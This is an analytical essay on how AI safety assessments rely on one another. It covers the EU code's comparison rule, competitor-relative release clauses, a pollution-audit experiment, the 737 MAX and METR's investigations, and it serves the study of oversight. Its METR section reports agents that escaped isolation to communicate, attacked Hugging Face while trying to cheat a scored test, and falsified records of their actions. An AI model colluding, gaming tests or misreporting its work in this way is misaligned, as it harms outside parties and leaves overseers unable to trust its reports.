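An outsider should judge each issue separately, since an organisation can make its own assessment of cyberattacks but defer to the leading developer on biological weapons. Where the checks conflict, an organisation's actions should count for more than the pressure it is under. SaferAI, for example, takes money from an early Anthropic investor but has still lowered Anthropic's rating.

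A smaller developer with 34 matching answers out of 40 and seven matching changes out of ten is clearly close to the leading developer. Informed reliance is the best explanation if it can produce notes showing what it checked before each change and why it rejected the other three. Deference is more likely if it has no notes and usually moved within days. Many organisations will have too short a record to decide. With only three revisions and a 20% match rate among comparable organisations, two or more matches would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the verdict should be "unknown".

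| Explanation | Money, access and control | Documents | Response to changes | What its agreement adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | The leading developer could take away little, or the organisation has criticised it despite the risk | Gives its own test results for matching answers | Sometimes moves first and sometimes refuses to move, citing its own evidence | Up to a full second opinion, less if both are prone to the same errors |
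| Shared source | Often no tie between the two | Most matches disappear once the outsider removes laws and templates | Moves when the source changes, at about the same time as unconnected organisations | Little beyond the source itself |
| Informed reliance | Ties are possible, but staff have the skill and authority to say no | Credits the leading developer and explains what it checked | Usually moves later, after a documented review, and rejects some changes | Something, depending on how many mistakes the review would catch |
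| Deference | Ties are common but not necessary; often nobody on the staff could do the assessment | Many matches on points no law or template covers, with no reasons of its own | Moves soon after the leading developer, even without new evidence, and never first | Almost nothing |

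## When a smaller developer may rely on another developer's assessment

The most detailed rule on what a smaller developer should check before relying on a leading developer's assessment comes from the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary means of complying with the AI Act. It lets a company skip part of the work on a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The rule is in the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online.

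Few small companies have to follow that chapter, because it covers models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Small developers such as Pleias and Aleph Alpha are still among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and any developer can use the rule as a checklist.

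### The European rule, step by step

A company applies the rule to each kind of risk separately, so its model may qualify with respect to cyberattack risk but not biological weapons risk.

1. Choose a safe reference model. Either the model was on the market before the EU published the chapter in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The company must also have no other good reason to think the reference model's risks unacceptable.
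2. Confirm that it can see enough of the reference model, including its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. Look for new ways to cause harm. The new model fails if the company can foresee a materially different route to disaster.
4. Compare the two models on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities that matter for the risk. The new model must not score higher on any of them, though the company may disregard negligible errors and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
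5. Look for any other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.
6. Leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and whatever the company doesn't know about the reference model.

The rule works best within one company's range of products. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI gave the example of a developer that trains three models together, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it has little reason to assess Sonnet from scratch.

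A model that qualifies doesn't need an outside evaluation before release. After release, its developer doesn't have to give free access to independent evaluators, whom the code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model or, if all its models qualify, of its safety framework. If the model qualifies on every risk the developer has identified, the developer no longer has to send the AI Office updates on it every six months. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model and justify its use of the rule to the AI Office.

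Because of these exemptions, the AI Office is almost the only outsider that can check whether the two models are similar. A customer may never learn that a company has relied on a comparison. CSET criticised the code for requiring companies to publish so little, which it said significantly reduces public scrutiny.

A reference model can also lose that status. If researchers showed in March that it gave novices real help with a biological weapon, a company relying on it would have until September to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped. The company might have to update its own report sooner, because the code requires an update within a reasonable time when a serious incident involving a similar model undermines the case for safety. Someone at the company has to follow news about the reference model for as long as the company relies on it, which is difficult once the specialists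 have left.

The rule is weakest in its treatment of older models. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment. Long public use may have revealed its worst faults, but only those that someone looked for or found by chance.

### Why a rival's closed model rarely qualifies

The code presumes that a company can see enough of a model if it built the model or has all the information needed to assess it in full, including the parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Developers of closed models guard their parameters closely. A smaller company could try to argue that it knows enough without them, but it would then need a wider safety margin to cover what it couldn't see.

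Published documents don't fill the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the code, divides biological and chemical capabilities into three tiers. It mentions preset test results that would suggest a model had reached a new tier, but doesn't list them. A rival can learn from it what worries OpenAI, but not how close a particular model came to a threshold.

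A smaller developer can rely on even less of another developer's work when assessing manipulation, one of the four risks that the code requires every covered developer to assess. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with the risk. That monitoring covers only OpenAI's users, so it doesn't protect another company's customers.

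An openly published model is a more practical reference, because anyone can download its parameters and test it. The smaller company would still need to know how the developer trained the model and what safeguards it has.

A company that can't use the rule may still go without an outside evaluation under the code if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint one. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help.

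### Equal scores with weaker safeguards

Suppose a forty-person company's new model and a leading developer's model both score 70% on a test of general ability and 60% on 200 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The leading developer has judged its model's biological risk acceptable, and the smaller company would like to say the same about its own model.

The two models could differ in capability despite their equal scores. On a test of 200 questions, chance could hide a real difference of almost 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 points on a test of 2,000. The scores are also comparable only if both developers tried equally hard to bring out their models' abilities. If the leading developer removed its model's safeguards and gave it good tools, while the smaller company put each question to its model once, the smaller company's model may be more capable. OpenAI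 treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Even if the two models are equally capable, whether the smaller company can rely on the leading developer's assessment depends on why that developer judged its model acceptable. If the leading developer's model was too weak to help an attacker, the smaller company's model probably is too. But if the leading developer was relying on safeguards, equal scores suggest that the smaller company's model would be dangerous without equally strong safeguards.

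Leading developers increasingly depend on safeguards. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to filter what the model reads and writes, vet users who are exempt from the filters, reward people who report weaknesses, and keep searching for new jailbreaks. A company that copied only the assessment's conclusion would not have these safeguards.

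Suppose a leading developer's model and a smaller company's model have identical benchmark scores, and without safeguards each would give a useful answer to 80% of dangerous requests. The leading developer's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and the smaller company's stop 80%. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the leading developer's model would answer 8 usefully and the smaller company's would answer 160, twenty times as many.

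If the smaller company publishes its model's parameters, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the figure could approach 800. The company also couldn't recall downloaded copies if it later found a fault. The code lists both the release method and the ease of removing safeguards as sources of risk, so it would be very hard for an open model to qualify by comparison with a closed one.

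| Part of the leading developer's assessment | Does it carry over? | What the smaller company must do |
|---|---|---|
| List of threats | Yes, as a starting point | Add threats specific to its own users and method of release |
| Design of the tests | Yes, if the tests are still current | Run them on its own model |
| Finding that the model is too weak to help an attacker | Provisionally | Show that its scores are no higher after equally thorough testing, with a margin for error |
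| Finding that the safeguards work | No | Attack its own safeguards, including by retraining an open model |
| Finding that the model doesn't deceive or sabotage | No | Test its own model, since different training can produce different behaviour |
| Finding that thieves can't easily steal the model | No | Check its own security, unless it is publishing the model anyway |

### Building on another company's model

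More of the assessment applies when a company builds its product on the leading developer's model. If the company uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer still protects the parameters and usually runs its own filters, so the company can reasonably cite the system card on those points. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers gets the parameters without the filters and monitoring that the original developer may run on its servers.

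A system card describes a particular version of a model under particular test conditions. The company building on that model may add instructions, connect it to patients' records, let it send messages or retrain it on the company's own data. Under the code, further training, new tools and new uses may be reasons for the original developer to revise its report. A company that makes the same changes should test the model again.

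The original developer can't test for a use it doesn't know about. Under the code, its tests must match the ways it expects people to use the model, including in products it plans to build the model into. The same applies to products built on similar models, but only if the developer knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model. A small company with an unusual product should therefore tell the developer about it and ask which tests came closest to that use. Under the code, developers should also make it easy for such companies to report incidents.

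For a clinic chatbot, a useful citation would name the exact version of the model and the result the company is relying on, rather than say only that the chatbot is "built on a model that passed rigorous safety testing." The company might write that it relies on the developer's tests of whether the model will help with biological weapons, that it has not retrained the model, and that its own clinician tested the medical advice in 300 conversations. It should also say who will repeat those tests when the developer replaces the model.

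### Judging risk by what competitors have released

Under the European rule, the test is generally whether a model is as safe as one whose risks somebody has found acceptable. Some developers also compare their models with other companies' models under a competitor-relative clause, but they assess how much danger their own model would add to what competitors have already released, even if those releases were unsafe.

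Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company normally doesn't release a model with "high" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. But a clause from April 2025 says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective".

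Other developers have similar clauses. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the second, allows the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat.

The argument for these clauses is that holding back a model does little good when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. The code accepts a version of the first argument. It exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by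 stealing the weaker model.

That reasoning is sound when the alternative is free and has no safeguards. It is weaker when the other models have safeguards, because each new model gives an attacker another chance. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past any one model's safeguards, and the chances are independent, the attacker has a 19% chance of getting past at least one of two models and a 41% chance with five, about four times the risk from a single model, even though none of the five is more dangerous than the others.

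Developers' standards can also fall together. If every company may release a model that raises the existing risk by up to 10%, ten successive releases could bring the risk to about 2.6 times its original level without any company breaking its rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. One protection is a fixed baseline, which doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices uses tools from 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 for the most advanced biological and chemical threats.

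Anthropic's current policy allows the company to argue that a model adds little to the risk from other developers' models, but makes it harder to do so unnoticed. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if the added risk is small. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on such an argument, it must compare its model with competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

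The policy can also raise Anthropic's standards. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that the model is safe, Anthropic will delay its own models until it matches or exceeds their precautions. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition holds.

A small company would know even less, so it has particular reason not to copy a clause that judges a release's risk relative to competitors' models. It might justify a release by pointing to a leading developer's model, when that developer had justified the model by pointing to someone else's. Each company could truthfully say that it had added little risk, even though nobody had found the total risk acceptable.

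### Which small developers state laws exempt

American state laws don't require most small developers to publish a safety framework. California's S.B. 53 requires one from companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the European threshold) and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act also uses a $500 million revenue threshold, and Illinois limits its audit requirement to large frontier developers.

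The revenue threshold exempts small companies from a cost they may be unable to afford, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with $30 million in revenue can publish a capable model that anyone can download. Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. That could help a small company if its model clearly belonged to the category and the analysis also covered the model's safeguards and method of release.

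### What medicines regulators do

Medicines regulators have long faced the same problem, because many countries can't afford to assess every new drug from the beginning. Under the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on good reliance practices, a national regulator may give significant weight to another regulator's assessment, but it remains responsible for its own decision and free to reach a different one.

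A regulator relying on another's assessment has to confirm that the drug it is considering is essentially the same as the one assessed, and to consider local differences. A vaccine that is stable in a cool country may spoil in a hot one, and a drug's benefits may depend on which diseases are common. The guidance asks regulators to be open about when and how they rely on others, and to keep enough expertise to judge the assessments they use, even when they don't repeat the laboratory studies.

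A small AI developer could adopt most of this directly. It would check that it was using the version of the model that was assessed, consider how its customers differed from the other developer's, disclose what it had relied on, and put a named person in charge of the decision. That person would need the power to refuse a release, or the company would not really be taking responsibility.

One difference between medicines and AI is harder to overcome, because a system card comes from the company that sells the model. A medicines regulator relies mainly on another regulator or a trusted institution, neither of which profits from selling the drug. Relying on a system card is closer to trusting a drug manufacturer's own account of its trials. A small developer would come nearer to the WHO's arrangement by using a report from an outside evaluator with deep access to the model, and by reading the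 report's criticisms as well as its conclusion.

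## What dependent assessment does to oversight: the evidence

A report from an outside evaluator is better than a developer's own account only if the evaluator has examined the evidence and is willing to publish what it finds. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on AI companies to test how much this depends on who chooses, pays and checks the evaluator. The best available experiment involved factories in western India, mostly textile plants.

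### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state pollution board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly assigning about half of them to a new system with four parts.

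1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
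4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the same colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, a passed audit was almost no evidence that a factory was obeying pollution limits. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. Since auditors reported only 7% over the limit, at least 52 of every 59 offenders must have passed. Between 56% and 63% of the factories that passed were therefore over the limit, compared with 59% of all factories. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the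 limit, where they would attract little attention. Many auditors probably took no readings, since the usual fee was less than the cost of taking them.

The new system made the reports much more accurate. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported legal readings 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported legal readings 18 points less often at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

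The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a unit based on how much readings vary between factories. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could have been due to chance.

The board's penalties probably explain that pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power over 70% of the time. For factories only slightly over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. If the board had punished no one, more honest reports might not have changed how much factories polluted.

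The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on the reports. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the estimated improvement to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think the readings were real, including the factories' past violations. They estimated, very tentatively, that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

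The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked. The regulator was also unusually cooperative. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the pollution board approved the changes and had people on the study team.

### Which parts apply to followers

Random assignment and central payment matter most for evaluators that a developer chooses and pays. An auditor in Gujarat could lose a customer by reporting the truth, and so could a consulting firm that a leading developer hires as its evaluator. But a small AI company that adopts Anthropic's view of biological risk isn't trying to win Anthropic's business, so it has no such conflict of interest for central payment to remove.

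The other parts apply more widely. The higher fee covered the cost of taking measurements, and followers often can't afford tests. Repeat measurements would also expose a company that had made a claim without testing it, whatever its motive. If an outside laboratory retested one in five of the products that small developers called safe, each developer would have a reason to run the tests first.

An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy because few safety verdicts can be checked as quickly as a pollution reading. It could still reward accurate test results, since another laboratory can repeat the test.

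Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They added the bonus a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. This suggests the money mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. The repeat visits may also have helped. When the engineers began checking factories under the old system too, auditors whose client had recently been checked became more accurate in their work under that system.

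Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution, since the same firms that filed false reports on one factory filed much better ones on another. They needed a reason to do the work rather than training, whereas a follower that has let its specialists go would need both. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about skilled assessors with bad incentives, but much weaker evidence about organisations that sincerely repeat a conclusion they can no longer check.

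### The Boeing 737 MAX

The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX is closer to that second problem, because aviation authorities relied on one another without any of them hoping to win the others' business. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 346 people. A new flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input, played a central role in both accidents.

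The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design in 2017. Under a programme called organization designation authorization, it lets selected employees of the manufacturer do some of the checking and approve some design changes on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than most government engineers could, but Boeing pays their salaries.

Other countries' authorities relied on the FAA in turn. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed normally leads its certification, and the others review selected parts before accepting the result. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* refers to the FAA's "long-established primacy" among the world's aviation bodies. Several authorities had approved the MAX by the time it was flying in Indonesia and Ethiopia, but for the crucial system, those approvals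 rested largely on the manufacturer's work.

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of its own staff, NASA experts and foreign aviation authorities. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Because of this and its limited involvement, the FAA could not have properly assessed the checks Boeing proposed for MCAS, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

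So the FAA had lost some of its ability to tell when Boeing's work needed a closer look. It could have looked harder only if someone on its staff had understood what MCAS did and why it was dangerous. The faults were not especially hard to see once people examined the system. The FAA's later list of safety issues included the aircraft's reliance on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and MCAS's ability to reset and push the nose down again.

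The foreign authorities stopped following the FAA almost immediately after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day, March 11, 2019, and the European Union's aviation agency did so on March 12. The FAA waited until March 13. It cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, but the European agency carried out its own review and test flights before clearing it in January 2021 on slightly different terms. For example, the European agency explicitly allowed pilots to silence a stall warning that had gone off by mistake.

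The Europeans evidently had the skills to assess the aircraft once they decided to use them. But they might still have missed the fault in 2017, because they would have been reading documents from the same manufacturer, without two accidents to direct their attention to MCAS. The case is good evidence that several approvals can involve very little separate examination, but weaker evidence that more examination would have prevented the crashes.

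It is also a single case that people study because it ended in disaster. Under the same arrangement, regulators approved many aircraft that flew safely, and countries without aircraft engineers of their own benefited from the FAA's expertise. Nobody can calculate from one failure how often reliance goes wrong, or whether separate certification in every country would have saved enough lives to justify the duplicated work.

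AI has similar chains. A nonprofit may endorse a small developer's product because the small developer has adopted a leading developer's safety framework. The small developer, in turn, may assume that the leading developer's tests cover its product. Both can believe in good faith that someone earlier in the chain has checked the product.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

Nobody has measured how much this kind of reliance harms AI oversight. There is better evidence, mostly from METR, about what an organisation with its own staff and access can find. METR's funding and its dependence on developers for access came up in the first check.

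In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had falsified small parts of what they appeared to have done.

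The outsiders improved the investigation by asking for more data. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 records. They then traced who had written 100 randomly chosen agent messages, and estimated from this that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An organisation that had only read OpenAI's account could not have done any of this.

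OpenAI still set the scope of the investigation. It chose the dates, and the agreement left out similar behaviour during earlier training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of its safeguards. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had already recommended for such an investigation. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement also excluded several of METR's other questions, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

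OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They said the published report noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

Few evaluators admit to the pressure that dependence creates, but one footnote gives unusually direct evidence of how it can affect an assessment. The investigators wrote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgements during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, though readers can't tell which judgements were affected.

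The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They couldn't read all 1,300 records, so they had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 of computing for this for free. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. One analysis agent failed to make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no clear lies in the analysis, but they couldn't rule them out.

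OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists technical reports from OpenAI and two independent research firms. METR worked from OpenAI's data, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, so the two reports don't count as separate investigations that happened to agree. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

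### Agreeing with Anthropic for different reasons

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is a clearer case of independent agreement. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR saw serious enough problems in the survey behind that argument that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

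METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. A legislator who saw only the matching ratings would miss how the two assessments differed. METR's agreement was valuable because it rested partly on evidence that Anthropic hadn't used, so METR's conclusion could stand even if the survey turned out to be worthless.

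Anthropic also revised its report in response to the review, and in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR no longer objected to how the report presented the evidence. METR published its original review alongside the new one, so readers can see its original objections. METR (2026) had done the same in March when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on whether its model might commit sabotage. If METR had published only its final verdicts, it would have seemed to agree with Anthropic from the start.

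In May, METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for focusing on full automation and overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research, a criticism that soon mattered more.

### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

In November 2026, METR reported that this speed-up was probably already happening. After an 11-week investigation, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI in its research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

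The best public evidence is a trend in test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the employees' estimates as hard to interpret and compared them with other evidence. If it had simply accepted them, it might have reached a far more dramatic conclusion.

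METR's access to unreleased models also made a difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change in speed, but that the internal models made this explanation much harder to defend. Thezvi adds that METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, so they were not just confirming what they already believed.

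Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because Anthropic was comparing its research with the same research done without AI, while METR was comparing recent progress with past progress. Anthropic's report also covered events only up to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the company's report but had not.

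METR's independence had limits here as well. Anthropic supplied the test scores and combined them using its own version of a public index. It withheld a small amount of relevant information as too sensitive, and two of its researchers helped collect and analyse the data. Anthropic also had less to lose from this finding than from METR's criticism in May. Faster progress might impress investors before its stock-market debut, and it supported Amodei's case for slowing the whole industry. The report is therefore better evidence of what access can reveal than of METR's willingness to displease Anthropic.

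The public can check only part of METR's assessment. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress. Their agreement allowed METR to say how much access it had received, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its conclusions depended on that material, as some did.

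Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The second reason is serious because publishing the evidence could increase the danger it describes.

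But the redactions also make readers depend on METR. A university with excellent researchers can examine the test scores, but it has to trust METR for much of the rest. The August investigation required less trust, since METR could say that every important omission was noted in the text.

All these companies volunteered for METR's assessments, and a company with more to hide might not have. The assessments also can't show how much worse oversight becomes when a nonprofit or a smaller developer repeats a leading developer's conclusion. To measure that, researchers would need something like the Gujarat experiment. They could pay for testers at a randomly chosen half of a group of small developers, then retest all the developers' products and count the hazards each developer had missed.

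### When common standards and shared expertise help

Dependence on a shared method can also improve oversight. The Gujarat researchers could detect false reports only because auditors and engineers followed the same procedures, measuring the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. If their methods had differed, an auditor could have blamed any discrepancy on the method. AI evaluators would also benefit from agreeing on how to run a test and record its result.

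In another example, the aviation panel brought together experts from ten regulatory bodies to write one report. This reduced the number of separate opinions but let the experts combine what they knew. Their report identified weaknesses that the separate approvals had not revealed. METR likewise gained from working with Anthropic's specialists, who understood the data better than any outsider could.

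Using one method for several companies also makes the results easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though four evaluators using four methods might have caught more kinds of problems. Borrowed conclusions can also help when nobody would otherwise have done any research, as in the model of shareholder voting.

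Formal standards did little in Gujarat until somebody checked the results. Auditors already needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet the board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

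Assessors who follow the same procedure can also miss the same problems. Factories in both groups knew in advance when an auditor would visit, so they could have turned on their pollution controls just for that day. A second auditor who made an appointment would have missed this too, but an engineer who arrived unannounced might have caught it. Shared methods seem most useful when some assessors are free to depart from them, though nobody has compared AI oversight with and without common standards.

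### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors report more honestly when someone else chooses, pays and checks them | Duflo and colleagues' experiment, in which false reports of compliance fell by about 80% | Strong for auditors in Gujarat; untested for AI evaluators |
| More honest reports reduce harm | Pollution fell in the same experiment, mainly at the worst factories | Moderate; it probably depended on the regulator's penalties |
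| Organisations do less research of their own when they can follow someone else | Records of how mutual funds vote | Moderate for funds; indirect for AI |
| Several approvals can rest on very little separate examination | The 737 MAX review | Strong for that case, but one case can't show how often it happens |
| Outsiders with staff and access can find evidence that the public would otherwise lack | METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic | Moderate; few cases, all at companies that agreed to take part |
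| An evaluator's need for future access can affect what it writes | Wijk and colleagues' account of their own drafting | Direct but limited; they did not say what changed |
| Redactions stop others from checking an assessment | METR's November report and McCandlish's response to it | Strong for that report |
| Common standards and shared expertise can improve oversight | Standard measurements in Gujarat and the joint aviation panel | Moderate outside AI; little direct evidence within it |
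| Followers' agreement has made AI oversight worse | No direct measurement; the argument rests on probability theory and other industries | Plausible but unproven |

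## Ways to restore independence, and their costs

A remedy for one kind of dependence can be useless against another. Secure funding would let an evaluator criticise Anthropic without worrying about next year's salaries. It would not help a company of thirty people with no biologist, or a nonprofit that has never considered whether it agrees with Anthropic. The remedies range from an afternoon's work to programmes costing tens of millions of dollars a year.

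### A common fund to pay evaluators

Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate it, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common AI Assessment Fund, so that developers would no longer pay their assessors directly. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that was about $10 million to $50 million per company, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500 share index. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors,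 rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. Even the smallest company contribution would nearly equal the forum's entire $12 million AI Safety Fund.

Because contributions rise with spending, one company could still dominate the fund. Suppose one company spends $100 billion and four others spend $25 billion each. The first would pay $50 million of the fund's $100 million, and the fund would have to halve its work if that company left. The company could also influence the fund without choosing any assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to set eligibility rules and approve a list of methods, with advice from industry. The company could use that advice to keep an inconvenient method off the list, which would protect it better than hiring a friendly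 assessor.

The fund could ask for several years' money in advance, so that a company would gain little by leaving, and give each contributor one vote regardless of how much it paid. It could also choose assessors at random, as in Gujarat, from those qualified to examine the risk. Random selection achieves little if only two evaluators can do the job, which may be true of some risks today.

If every evaluator depended entirely on this fund, a mistake in its priorities would affect them all, so they would be safer with some other income. METR, for example, also has support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

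### Evaluators inside the companies

Funding doesn't help an evaluator that can't see the evidence. The employee-level access that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 would solve that problem. According to Outlook India, Amodei wanted evaluators to use this access to assess whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.

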